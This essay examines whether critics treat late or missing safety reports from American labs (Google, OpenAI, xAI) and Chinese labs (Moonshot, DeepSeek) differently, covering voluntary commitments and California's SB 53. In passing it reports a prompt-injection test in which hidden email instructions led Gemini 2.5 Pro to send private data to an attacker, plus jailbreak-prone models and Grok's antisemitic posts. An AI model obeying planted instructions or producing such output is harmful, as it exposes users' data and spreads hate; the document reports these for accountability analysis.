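# Uneven scrutiny of safety lapses at Western and Chinese AI labs

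## What labs promised to publish, and how to test for a double standard

In most of the world, a company that trains a large AI model decides for itself when the model is safe enough to release. Outsiders can follow that decision mainly through the system card, or model card, in which the developer reports how it tested the model, what risks it found and what safeguards it added. The leading American labs have promised to publish such reports, but several have released models with a late report or none. Chinese labs have released strong models with little safety documentation. Researchers, journalists and governments have reacted unevenly to these lapses. There may be good reasons for some of the differences, but others may depend only on where a lab has its headquarters, and that bias could favor either American or Chinese labs.

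Two releases in July 2025 make the difficulty concrete. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July; Willison (2025), in *Grok 4*, noted the next day that the model sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering controversial questions. On 11 July Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup then two years old, released Kimi K2, which Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, thought might be the largest open-weight model yet. (Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model.)

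xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, and researchers at rival labs publicly objected. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported for Fortune that Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Kimi K2 received gentler treatment on this point. Moonshot's published safety tests for the model appear in a technical report by the Kimi Team (2025), *Kimi K2*, which cites a leaderboard of 17 July, so Moonshot finished the report after releasing the model. Jack Clark, who leads policy at Anthropic, reviewed the model ten days after its release. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 421*, called it "a decent model" and compared its benchmark scores with those of American models, but did not mention safety documentation.

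Moonshot's K2 also drew suspicion, but over trade and data. An analyst quoted in TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals US with cheap open model* likened cheap Chinese models to the dumping of goods below cost, and advised companies to be careful about giving their data to China. In these pieces, only xAI was accused of recklessness over missing paperwork, but they are a handful of articles and posts, not a count of the coverage. One critic of xAI, Boaz Barak of OpenAI, did mention a Chinese lab. In Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, he named DeepSeek among the labs that customarily publish safety cards. He added that even DeepSeek R1, which is easy to jailbreak (to trick into answering requests it should refuse), at least sometimes needs the jailbreak.

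### What a system card contains, and why its date matters

A useful card lets a reader see how test results led to safeguards. For example, a developer might test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon by having experts try to extract such help, with and without attempts to get around the model's refusals. If the model helps, the developer may add filters, retrain the model or hold it back. The card should record what the testers tried, how often they succeeded and what the developer then changed. It also covers the tasks the model fails at and the uses the developer considers unsuitable.

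A company can do all of this without publishing any of it, so a missing card is weak evidence that nobody tested the model, though it is good evidence that outsiders can't check the testing. This was Marks's complaint about xAI. He wondered which evaluations the company had run and whether it had run them properly.

The date also matters because a report published after release cannot inform the decision to release. The developer may have finished its tests in time, but hospitals, schools and software firms have begun to build on the model without knowing the results. In *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute compared this with cars and planes, which nobody would rush to market and only afterwards check for safety.

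The comparison slightly overstates the value of cards that are published on time. A regulator inspects a plane before it carries passengers, whereas a card published on launch day gives outsiders no say in the launch. Publishing on time still makes the company commit to its findings before it knows how the launch will go, and gives users those findings from the first day.

The harm a late report can do also depends on how the model is released. A company that hosts its model on its own servers can change or withdraw it when a problem is found, as xAI did when it adjusted Grok 4's instructions within days of launch. Moonshot can correct later versions of K2 but cannot recall copies people have already downloaded. By this reasoning, a late report is a worse lapse for an open-weight model than for an equally capable hosted one.

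### What the companies promised

The Biden administration announced the main American promise on 21 July 2023, as a set of voluntary commitments from seven companies. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI was not among them. Under the sixth commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), each company publishes a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should include safety evaluations (including of dangerous capabilities, as far as it is responsible to disclose them), significant limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

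This text has two gaps that have mattered since. It sets no deadline, so a company that publishes a month late can claim that it technically complied. The scope is also ambiguous. The commitments cover only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, practically every major model of 2025 is in scope. If it means the time of a model's release, only a model more powerful than everything already on the market is in scope, and a lab whose model trails a competitor's has no duty to publish. Nolan and Kahn used the second reading in their report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and still judged that model almost certainly in scope. In October 2023 Google and other companies also agreed to follow a G7 code of conduct with a similar promise of public reporting.

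The most widely signed promise was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024. AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not among them. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

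The signatories affirmed, as part of current best practice, that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". They also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, with thresholds beyond which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They promised to be open with the public about how they carry this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. Even then, they should share the details with trusted actors such as their home governments.

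The Seoul text also sets no due date for the report on a particular model, and it doesn't mention "system cards". A strict reader could therefore say that xAI had broken no deadline in it in July 2025. The looser reading seems better, because a promise to report a model's limitations publicly has little point if the company can wait until long after people have come to depend on the model, and because the signatories described the practice as something they already did. But xAI violated the spirit of the commitment more than its letter, and the same is true of every Western lab whose system card came late.

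*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers of the Seoul summit approached several Chinese companies beforehand and that only Zhipu signed. In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese firms signed domestic AI Safety Commitments, which a think tank under China's industry ministry announced. The wording is close to Seoul's and in places identical. Signatories promise to test their models for severe threats, to be transparent about capabilities and limitations, and to adopt specific safety measures for open-source projects. The document lacks Seoul's emphasis on red lines and on what a company does when it crosses one. A critic who excuses DeepSeek because it never signed at Seoul overlooks that it has promised transparency too, though to a different audience.

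### What the law requires

California made the practice a legal duty for developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model, whereas the voluntary promises left the timing open. Every frontier developer must report details such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of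 Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

The duty covers only "catastrophic risk", which means, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or does a billion dollars of damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or loss of control. It does not cover a chatbot praising Hitler, as an earlier version of Grok did in the week Grok 4 launched.

The definitions do not depend on a developer's nationality. A frontier developer is any "person" who trains a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Deployment includes making a model available for others to copy and modify, so releasing open weights counts. In practice, however, the compute threshold separates the two countries' labs. DeepSeek's models as of October 2025 fell below it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), although US government testers had found them much easier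 to jailbreak than comparable American models.

For Kimi K2 one can do the sum. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The Kimi Team give 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, so

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is less than a thirtieth of California's threshold. The estimate leaves out the later reinforcement learning, which counts towards the threshold, but this would have to use many times more compute than the original training to make up the difference. A San Francisco lab that trained the same model would not have to report to California either. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

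The European Union's rules have a wider scope but require less public disclosure. Its AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 and covers any company that places one on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk; on the estimate above, K2 would fall below even that threshold. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 is one way for developers to show that they comply. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a report on a systemic-risk model before placing it on the market, but has to publish a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operating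 in the state, including foreign ones. It is unclear how either California or New York would collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States.

Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China has had to keep the model's output within content rules, which bar, for example, material that threatens state power or national unity. If the service can influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The results go to the regulator, and the public learns little beyond the fact that the service has registered. This partly explains why Chinese firms publish less. It is only a partial excuse, because filing with a regulator does not prevent a company from also publishing a model card. Rules aimed at what a chatbot tells Chinese users also do little for someone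 abroad who has downloaded the weights and wants to know whether the model will help with a cyberattack.

### A test for a double standard

A double standard is different treatment of cases that are alike in every respect the critic says matters. A test for one compares cases that match in those respects and differ only in the developer's country. Arguments about AI releases repeatedly cite five such respects: what the lab did, what it had promised, how capable the model was, whether the lab released open weights or kept the model on its own servers, and what harm followed. The two July 2025 cases match poorly on these points.

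| Respect | Grok 4 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | No system card at release | Published safety tests in a technical report finished after release |
| Promise | xAI signed at Seoul | Moonshot was not among the signatories in May 2024 |
| Capability | Ahead on most major benchmarks, by xAI's own results | A few months behind the US frontier, in Clark's view |
| Form of release | Hosted | Open weights |
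| Harm | Antisemitic posts by an earlier Grok that same week | No comparable incident in Clark's review |

The promise, the capability and the harm each give critics some reason to be harder on xAI, while the form of release gives them a reason to be harder on Moonshot. With so many differences between the cases, we can infer almost nothing from the gap in reception about the role of nationality, because critics who didn't care where a lab is based could have produced the same gap.

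The comparison depends on what "the critic says matters", because people who complain about the same release may be making different charges. Someone who accuses xAI of breaking its word is relying on the Seoul signature, and can consistently say nothing about Moonshot. Marks alleged recklessness and a departure from the practice of "other major AI labs", and a lab can be reckless without having signed anything. By that standard, releasing a powerful model with no safety report is reckless whether the lab is in Shanghai or San Francisco. If such a critic looked closely at a Chinese release of similar power and let it pass, that would be real evidence of a double standard, one that was lenient towards the Chinese lab, perhaps because nobody expected better. Marks's post alone does not show this, because people write about the models they happen to be thinking about, and he may not have considered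 K2.

Comparing how one critic or agency treats two labs is therefore more informative than comparing the general mood. It also helps to separate the responses of researchers and campaigners, the press, and governments. Researchers address colleagues who might change their behaviour, and may see little use in addressing a foreign firm that is not listening. Newspapers favour names their readers know, such as Musk's. A government's powers depend on the harm. For example, a data protection authority can act on where a chatbot stores its users' conversations, but not on a missing system card. A lab may fare worse with one of these audiences and better with another, which an average of the three would hide.

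Equal treatment can mislead as well. If a regulator sends the same mild letter to a lab that published its tests a week late and to one that never ran any, it may be favouring the second lab. The content of a criticism also matters, along with its harshness. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) complained of a week in which Washington and Beijing argued over whose models other countries should use, while the more important news was about what a model had done. A model's country of origin can matter when the worry is where data goes or which government can compel a company to cooperate. But it has no bearing on whether a developer tested its model for help with weapons, and a critic who cites it on that question is no longer assessing the lab's conduct.

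## Late and missing safety reports at Google and OpenAI

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025. The company said the model beat rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins", but published no safety report. Information about the testing came out in pieces over the next five months, some of it only because journalists kept asking.

| Date in 2025 | Days since release | What Google disclosed |
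|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Benchmark results, nothing on safety tests |
| 2 April | 8 | That it had tested the model internally before release, and that a report was "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | 22 | A first model card, without results on dangerous capabilities |
| 28 April | 34 | An updated card with those results and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| Late June | About 90 | A longer technical report |
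| 29 August | 157 | The names of some testers, and that the British government's testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), received the model only after release |

### What the cards contained

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in its version of 16 April, has seven numbered pages, about two of which concern safety. Google reported five automated measures, each as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. In text conversations, for example, violations of its content rules fell by 3.6 percentage points. Google did not give the older model's rate, so readers could not tell how often the new model broke the rules. Google said the model's main safety limitations were that it refused some harmless requests and sounded preachy when it refused. Google also wrote that it had tested the model under its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on risks of severe harm,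 but it included no results and promised a separate report soon.

TIME reported that Google published those results twelve days later, when it expanded the card to 17 pages. The framework covers four kinds of risk: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; the automation of AI research; and models that deceive the people overseeing them. For each, Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. It sets an alert threshold well below each level.

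The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model had not reached any critical level but had crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. In a new test set, the March release solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges, which Google rated at the level of an experienced security professional. Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within a few months and said it was speeding up its safeguards. On weapons, the model gave accurate and detailed answers that might lower the barriers for an attacker with few resources, though it did not consistently get past the hardest steps.

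These findings show that the missing report contained useful information, though not that Google was wrong to release the model. For 34 days, anyone could use Gemini 2.5 Pro, but outsiders had no published results to help them judge whether its cyber skills called for extra precautions. A reader of the first card would have thought the model's main fault was excessive caution.

The longer report in June added results from a test in which Google's testers hid instructions in an email and asked the model to summarize the user's inbox. The attack succeeded if the model obeyed and sent the user's private details to the attacker. The most effective of three automated attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in about 64% of the 500 test scenarios. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro had done far worse, but a firm deciding whether to connect Gemini 2.5 Pro to its staff's email would have wanted this result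 in March.

### Did the tests come before the release?

The two versions of the card differ on when Google did its testing. In April, Google wrote that a range of evaluations, including the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations, had taken place "prior to release". In May, it dropped that phrase and moved the framework evaluations to a separate section. There it explained that its evaluations of the older Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level.

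This reasoning depends on the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. If Gemini 2.0 stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that the next model will not exceed both before the next round of tests. In Google's tests for cyberattacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold but did not reach the critical level, so the assumption held, though with a smaller margin than before. Google was still predicting a new model's risks from tests on an old one, and it had promised at Seoul to assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them.

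The edited sentence alone does not show that Google released the model untested, since the company may only have been tidying its prose. But its first statement to the press also raises doubts about the testing done before release. On 2 April a spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn that pre-release testing had included internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations", in which staff outside the model's team check matters such as compliance with content rules. The statement did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities. We think Google most likely did a good deal of ordinary safety testing before 25 March and finished at least some of the dangerous-capability work afterwards.

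Google's figures on AI research were also still changing. Google used RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks that take a skilled person several hours, and scored the model so that 1 equals a good human solution. In the May card, a corrected summary table gives an average of 0.73, but the text a few pages later still puts the model at roughly 10 to 30% of expert performance. Google had recalculated the table using the method of METR, the evaluation group behind the benchmark, and probably forgot to update the text. The error matters because Google used the low scores to argue that the model could not do much to speed up AI research. By June, Google reported that the best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best expert solutions, and it based its conclusion instead on an alert threshold set above human performance. The conclusion may well be right in both documents, but outsiders can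 see that the argument for it changed only because Google published the numbers.

### The "experimental" defence

Tulsee Doshi, who heads product for Gemini, gave Google's main defence on 3 April. She told TechCrunch that the March model was an "experimental" release. She said Google releases such models in a limited way, improves them using feedback, and publishes a model card when the production version launches. She added that Google had already run its safety tests.

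Days before Doshi spoke, Google had rolled out Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, and said it wanted to get the model to more people as soon as possible. The White House commitments apply to significant "public releases", and a model that anyone can use for free is a public release whatever its label. The case for delaying full paperwork is stronger when a developer first shows a model to a small group, because this can reveal faults before many people depend on the model, and requiring the paperwork could discourage it.

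Google's better defence, covered in the last section, is that neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline. On dates alone, then, the company broke the spirit of its promises but arguably not the letter. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that a Google spokesperson called any suggestion that the company had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate".

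The lack of a deadline in the Seoul commitments does not excuse Google's silence about outside testers. Signatories promised to explain "how, if at all," governments and other outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company may involve nobody, provided it says so. Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether the British or American government institutes had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google did not answer. The first model card did not mention outside testers, and the updated one mentioned them without naming them. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, makes much the same distinction in its timeline *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, calling the late report a violation in spirit and the silence about governments an explicit violation.

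We agree with that assessment. If Google had claimed commercial confidentiality, the claim would have been hard to believe, because it had previously acknowledged giving UK AISI earlier Gemini models and it eventually answered the question when TIME asked in August. Google then said that it had shared the model with UK AISI and with outside groups including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but that UK AISI had received it only after 25 March.

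This admission also changes how one should read Google's official reply to its critics, which said that its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. That is true, but most readers would take it to mean that UK AISI had examined the model before its public release. Google later said that its outside testing focused on the 6 May version and did not cover the final version released in June. It has not said that any outside group tested the March model before its release, so on 25 March the public had to rely on Google's own judgement without knowing it. This probably isn't a breach in itself, because the Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

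### Who objected, and what followed

The strongest criticism came within days from Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, which called the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory". It argued that when companies regulate themselves, outsiders can enforce good practice only if they can see what the companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned that their own models were close to being able to help someone build a biological weapon. Gemini 2.5 Pro was reportedly better than those models, which raised the question of whether it carried the same risk. The newsletter concluded that governments would have to regulate.

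After the first card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager" and described "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan report that he thought the omissions suggested Google had not finished its tests before the release, and perhaps still had not. He said Google might instead now be holding back results until it offered a model to all its users. He also objected to Google's plan to publish a full report only once per model family, because a version adapted for a task such as coding can behave quite differently from the original model.

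PauseAI turned the matter into a public campaign. It held what it described as its biggest protest yet, scheduled for 30 June, outside Google DeepMind's London office. Its volunteers also emailed their representatives to ask them to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) was published on 29 August with the backing of 60 parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The signatories accused the company of a "troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They asked it to count any publicly accessible model as deployed, to commit to a timetable for safety reports, and to disclose which agencies and other outsiders test each model and when they do so.

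The phrase "sixty parliamentarians" makes the signatories sound slightly more prominent than they were. The list has since grown to 63 names, including 14 members of the House of Commons. The others sit in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The letter also put the first "minimal" card a month after the release, when the gap was 22 days. But its central complaint about outside testers was accurate, and TIME's report on the letter revealed the information about UK AISI that Google had withheld since April.

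The letter had no legal force, and Google did not concede anything. In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), a Google spokesperson said the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its commitments. No British minister had the power to require more. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests, but in February 2025 reports emerged that the government had delayed its plans to regulate AI to stay closer to the Trump administration. At that year's AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance argued for putting growth ahead of safety in AI policy. None of the press accounts mentions a fine, a cancelled contract or a lost customer. Google was making the model widely available to American college students in the same month that the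 first card came out.

### Deep Research and GPT-4.1

OpenAI had done something similar a few weeks before Google. In February 2025 it released Deep Research, a tool that searches for material and writes reports, and published the system card 22 days later, by TIME's count. The company said it had done "rigorous safety testing" before the launch. Transformer noted that OpenAI provided some information about its tests when asked, which was more than Google had done by the time the newsletter went out.

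The delay for Deep Research was as long as the one before Google's first card, but nobody organized a letter or a protest about it, and the press mentioned it mostly as a supporting example in articles about Google. The difference was partly fair, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was by many accounts the best model in the world at its release, it immediately reached an enormous audience, and its first card left out the most important results. But Google's location also played a part, which had nothing to do with either company's conduct. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about other companies too and had concentrated on Google because it was close by, with DeepMind headquartered in London.

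OpenAI never planned to publish a safety report on GPT-4.1. When it released the model in April 2025, it said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, did better on many benchmarks. OpenAI did publish a safety report that same week for two of those models, o3 and o4-mini.

The White House commitments cover GPT-4.1 on a wider reading but not on a narrower one. The wider reading includes it because OpenAI advertised it as more capable than GPT-4o, a later model than the GPT-4 named in the commitments. OpenAI can claim the narrower reading in good faith, but it is a weak defense.

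A model's rank among its lab's models is a poor guide to what it can do. Kahn and Nolan point out that OpenAI found certain risks in GPT-4o but judged them to be below the level at which it would withhold a model. GPT-4.1 was more capable, and without a report nobody outside the company could tell whether its risks were still below that level. If a lab has to report only on its best model, then as that model improves, the lab can release increasingly dangerous lesser models without a report, including ones that would have needed a full card a year earlier.

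If trailing the frontier excuses OpenAI from publishing a system card for GPT-4.1, it also excuses Moonshot from publishing one for Kimi K2, which trailed the American frontier by a few months in Jack Clark's estimate. Most Chinese models of 2025 trailed it too, so the same excuse would cover them. A critic who thinks Moonshot should have published full safety results anyway must expect the same of OpenAI, unless the objection is that outsiders can download K2's weights but not GPT-4.1's. That would be a reason to ask more of Moonshot, but it wouldn't justify asking nothing of OpenAI.

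In the same week, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge whether a model is safe to release. It removed persuasion from the risks it would test for before release. According to Kahn and Nolan, it also said it would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. Some governance experts praised OpenAI for being open about the change, and others were alarmed. GPT-4.1 drew criticism mainly in the press, and Nolan was still citing it in August as an example of a company pulling back from its promises. She mentions no legal or commercial consequence.

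### California's law and GPT-5.3-Codex

All these arguments were about promises that no court could enforce. SB 53, a California law that the state's attorney general can enforce, has changed that for releases since January 2026. Early that year the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

The law also rules out two excuses used in 2025. It sets a deadline, so Google's 22-day delay would have been a clear breach if the law had been in force and Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the compute threshold. That threshold does not depend on benchmark rankings, so a developer cannot exempt a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, by pointing to a better one of its own.

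The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company like OpenAI. The stronger deterrent is probably the prospect of an official finding, which would bring publicity and questions from business customers. Nobody could put that kind of pressure on Google in March 2025.

### The record since then

Both companies have published fuller or faster reports since the spring of 2025, though not consistently. According to TIME, OpenAI published safety reports for GPT-5 and its other recent launches on the day of release. Google published a separate document on dangerous capabilities for Gemini 3 Pro, explaining how it identified and assessed the risks. Google had also made harmful manipulation its own risk category. OpenAI had dropped this kind of risk, which it called persuasion, from its required tests. Google took a more exploratory approach to possible misalignment, in which a model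 pursues aims its developers did not intend.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, dated February 2026, covers what was then the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. Much of what Google announced at its developer conference that year ran on the newer Gemini 3.5 models, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026). In July 2026, Andy Jones wrote in a post that no comparable safety report had appeared for the 3.5 models.

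One post is weak evidence that a document doesn't exist. It also matters which document is missing, because a developer can publish an ordinary model card without the longer report on dangerous capabilities, as Google did for twelve days in April 2025. But if Jones is right, this omission is harder to excuse than the earlier one, because Google had shown with Gemini 3 Pro that it could write such a report and could no longer say it hadn't understood what people expected.

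### What the critics had in common

Nearly all the critics in these cases judged the companies by their own commitments. Transformer quoted the White House commitments at length, Bankston stressed that the companies had made their promises voluntarily, and the parliamentarians cited a numbered paragraph of the Seoul text. This criticism is effective because a company can hardly reject a standard it chose. But, as with xAI and Moonshot, it works only against companies that signed. The result looks like leniency towards Chinese labs, even if the critics have no opinion about China. It also rewards companies for promising nothing, which is a good reason for critics not to rely on broken promises alone.

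The critics also asked for modest remedies: reports, timetables, the names of testers and, in several cases, legislation. None of them called for a ban on Gemini or ChatGPT, advised companies to stop buying them, or treated Google and OpenAI being American as part of the problem. Geography did put Google at a disadvantage in one way, since its London office was within reach of a London campaign group.

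Google and OpenAI each took 22 days to publish a first card within the same few months, but Google drew a protest and a parliamentary letter while OpenAI got a few sentences in the press. Differences in capability, reach, card quality and office location are enough to produce a gap of that size between two American companies. A difference in how a Chinese lab and an American one are received therefore counts as evidence about nationality only if it is larger than this gap or remains after checking those same factors.

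Transformer comes closest to a direct test, because a single author covered both countries in one issue. A few paragraphs below the attack on Google, the newsletter gave one line to DeepSeek's release of an improved V3 model. It noted the more permissive licence but did not say whether DeepSeek had published any safety tests. Much of the complaint against Google did not apply to DeepSeek, which had made no promise to the US government and had not just released what many considered the best model in the world. But the author's main argument, that without a report we cannot know how much risk society is taking on, applies to DeepSeek too, all the more because V3 is an open-weight model. This suggests that the author expected more of Google than of DeepSeek, though one line in a news roundup is weak evidence.

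## Grok 4 and Grok 4.5: release before the safety report

In the spring of 2025, Google and OpenAI published some safety reports weeks late. That July, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and would not tell reporters whether it would publish one. The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X, xAI's social network.

### The week of 8 July 2025

On Tuesday 8 July, the Grok chatbot on X began replying to users with antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". The next day, Musk said the bot had been "too eager to please" and promised a fix. Linda Yaccarino, the chief executive of X, resigned the same day, a few hours before xAI presented its new model (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

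xAI presented Grok 4 in an hour-long livestream late that night. Musk called it "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"*, and nobody on the stream mentioned the previous day's posts. The model was very strong. Willison cites a score of 73 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, against 70 for both OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and 68 for an updated DeepSeek R1. So xAI could not have argued, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.1, that its model was not at the frontier.

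xAI apologized for the "horrific behavior" and blamed the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before each conversation. Willison first suspected a line in the prompts xAI had made public, which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 12 July xAI blamed different lines, including one that told Grok it was not afraid to offend politically correct people. xAI had left those lines out of the prompts it published, so anyone who used them to work out what had gone wrong was looking in the wrong place.

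Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, thought it credulous to blame a prompt, because a similar change does not turn other companies' models into Nazis. We find this persuasive. Even if the prompt triggered the posts, Grok must have had too little training against writing such material if one careless instruction was enough to produce it. A developer can test for that weakness before release, and a system card is the place to report the result.

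A model card for Grok 4 could not have prevented the MechaHitler posts, since an older model wrote them. But xAI had not published safety tests for the older models either, and it soon found related faults in the new one. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and found the MechaHitler meme. xAI changed the prompts again to stop this and to keep the model from searching for Musk's views, and it published the changes.

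### The critics and their employers

Willison pointed out the missing card on 10 July. The complaint reached a wider audience when safety researchers at two rival labs made it too. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* quotes Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, who called the affair "completely irresponsible". Barak also wrote that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that its "companion mode" amplified users' emotional dependence. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the launch "reckless", focused on the lack of documented testing.

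Barak wrote that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor. He said "it's not about competition", but he still had a conflict of interest. OpenAI and Anthropic already published cards for most of their models, so a norm against releasing without one would be easy for them to follow and would embarrass xAI. This is more a reason to question why the critics spoke up than to doubt what they said, since anyone could check that the card was missing. People with no rival chatbot to sell had noticed too, including Willison. The newsletter article *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* also said that xAI had "not yet published a model card".

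Marks applied his standard to other American labs at least in part, acknowledging that Google and OpenAI "have issues" of their own. Barak described emotional dependence as a problem "we currently have", which concedes that it is not limited to Grok. But his main complaint, that there was no card and no information about safety tests, also fits GPT-4.1, which his own employer had released three months earlier. Al-Sibai does not report him raising that case. GPT-4.1 was a weaker model and had caused no scandal, so this is not strong evidence of favoritism, but it is the kind of omission one would expect from an employee.

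Marks said the other labs "at least do something, anything to assess safety pre-deployment and document findings", but xAI did not. He was accusing xAI both of not testing the model and of not documenting any tests. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, disputed the first accusation. He said it was "false" that xAI had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

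If Hendrycks was right, Marks had overstated his case, since he had no way of knowing what xAI did internally. The second accusation still stood, and it mattered because outsiders had to choose between the word of an adviser to xAI and that of a competitor's employee. An anonymous researcher on the forum LessWrong tried the model and reported "no meaningful safety guardrails". That is evidence of how readily Grok 4 answered harmful requests, but it doesn't show whether xAI tested the model, since xAI could have seen the same thing in its own tests and released it anyway.

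Barak's remark that even DeepSeek R1 sometimes needs a jailbreak, which implied that Grok did not, is unusual in this debate. The word "even" implies that readers would expect DeepSeek to do worst, but that expectation had some basis in R1's poor results on jailbreak tests and need not reflect a view about Chinese companies. Either way, an American critic used a Chinese lab as the better example, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Western researchers accuse only Chinese labs of recklessness.

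### The card that followed

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the line "Last updated: August 20, 2025", which is 42 days after the launch. xAI may have posted an earlier version, but Nolan could not find or get word of one by 17 July. The delay was therefore at least eight days and at most six weeks. The delays for Deep Research and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 22 days each, fall within that range, so we can't be sure that xAI was slower than its rivals. xAI stands out more for its silence in the meantime. Google had at least told reporters that a report was on its way.

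xAI organized the card around its Risk Management Framework, the company's policy on severe, large-scale harm. It names two main sources of such harm: people who misuse the model, and loss of control over the model itself. This gives some support to Hendrycks, because it shows that xAI had a method for assessing these risks, but a document published in August cannot settle how much of the testing xAI had finished by 9 July.

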